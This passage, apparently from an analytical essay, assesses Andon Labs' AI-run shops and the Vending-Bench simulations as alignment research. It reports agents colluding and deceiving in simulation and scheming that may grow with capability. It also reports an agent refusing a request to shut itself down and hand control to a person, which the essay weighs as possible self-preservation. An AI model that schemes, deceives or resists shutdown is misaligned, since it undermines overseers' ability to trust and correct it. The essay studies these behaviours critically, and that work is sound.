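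Andon Labs also wants the public and policymakers to know how capable these agents are, but the coverage conveys this unevenly. Backlund complained to Observer that when people focus on the failures, "the message that these are actually quite capable doesn't come across". Someone who has read only about the eggs would not expect the machines in Anthropic's offices to be profitable.

Vending-Bench 2 is the clearest case of a field finding being turned into a measurement. Futurism reports that Andon Labs added "real-world messiness" to the benchmark, including dishonest and unreliable suppliers, because of its experience with physical machines. Researchers could then give every model the same bad suppliers and compare the results.

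According to Andon Labs, the collusion and deception it had seen in the simulation since Claude Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to change its training for Opus 4.8, though deception returned with the next model, Fable 5. Andon Labs predicts that mistakes such as the email to the FBI will disappear as models get smarter, while scheming will get worse. GPT-6 Astra's high score and clean record suggest that scheming need not increase with ability.

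This history supports field experiments less than it first appears to. The physical shops inspired the simulation's dishonest suppliers, but the simulation exposed the collusion that led to new training. The office shop's costliest lesson was that customers can talk an agent into giving things away. The benchmark still doesn't test for this, because its customers can't haggle.

### Anecdotes, publicity and speed

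A single incident in a shop usually has several possible explanations. During the test before Fortune's conference, a Fortune employee asked the agent Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a person, and it refused. Lichtenberg writes that the refusal visibly gave Petersson pause, and that he mentioned a possible instinct for self-preservation. But the refusal could also have been sensible, since the journalists were trying to break the agent, and an agent that shuts down whenever a customer asks would be useless. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could send the same request many times, sometimes from the owner and sometimes from a stranger.

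Andon Labs has begun to build a tool for such tests. ZenML describes "digital clones", which copy a real deployment into a simulation so that researchers can run it repeatedly from the same point. They could rerun the situation in which Luna recommended a dismissal a hundred times with the human prompts and a hundred times without. The method should work best for the first few decisions after the copy. After that, the simulation has to generate the behavior of staff and customers, so the clone becomes another simulated shop.

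Publicity is a reason to be cautious about what the company chooses to tell, but it doesn't make a finding false. The objection that the experiments speed up the change they study is harder to answer. Andon Labs replies that "this future is coming regardless" and that it would rather go first while watching closely. That is reasonable for one store with two protected employees. Other companies were already selling AI employees, as Ratliff's start-up shows, so closing Andon Market would have delayed very little.

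The reply is weaker for Pion. Andon Labs advertised it with the words "Setup is trivial, the agents do the rest", and making something trivial to do will probably lead to more of it. The company says automated monitoring is its top priority, but an independent audit would be more reassuring. Blooloop also quotes the company's bleak forecast for workers, which is that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop" and that guarantees such as those it gives the store's employees will then become "intractable". A company that expects this has some duty to say at what point it would stop expanding.

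### What could change minds

Petersson has said that it is "fine" when parts of an automated company don't work, because this shows how far away full automation is. On that view, losses can postpone the forecast but not refute it. His Walmart estimate does have a date, though, which is mid-2028. Andon Labs also plans to keep Luna in the store for the full three-year lease and try new models as they appear. If sales stayed flat through several upgrades, optimists should conclude that the store needs something other than better models.

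Sceptics should be willing to accept a year of audited accounts from an ordinary shop as evidence that an AI can run a business. The accounts would have to include rent, wages, model usage and every hour of human intervention, and most customers would have to come for the goods rather than the AI. One such shop would show that it is possible, but estimating how often it works would take accounts from a few dozen, including the failures.

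A sceptic who doubts that field experiments help alignment research could ask for an example of a behaviour that first appeared in a real business, was then reproduced at a measured rate in a controlled test, and led a developer to change a model. No case so far clearly meets all three conditions. The argument for field experiments would also be weaker if simulations turned out to predict what agents do in real shops. Andon Labs could check this by publishing a digital clone's predictions for the coming month and comparing them with what the real agent then did.
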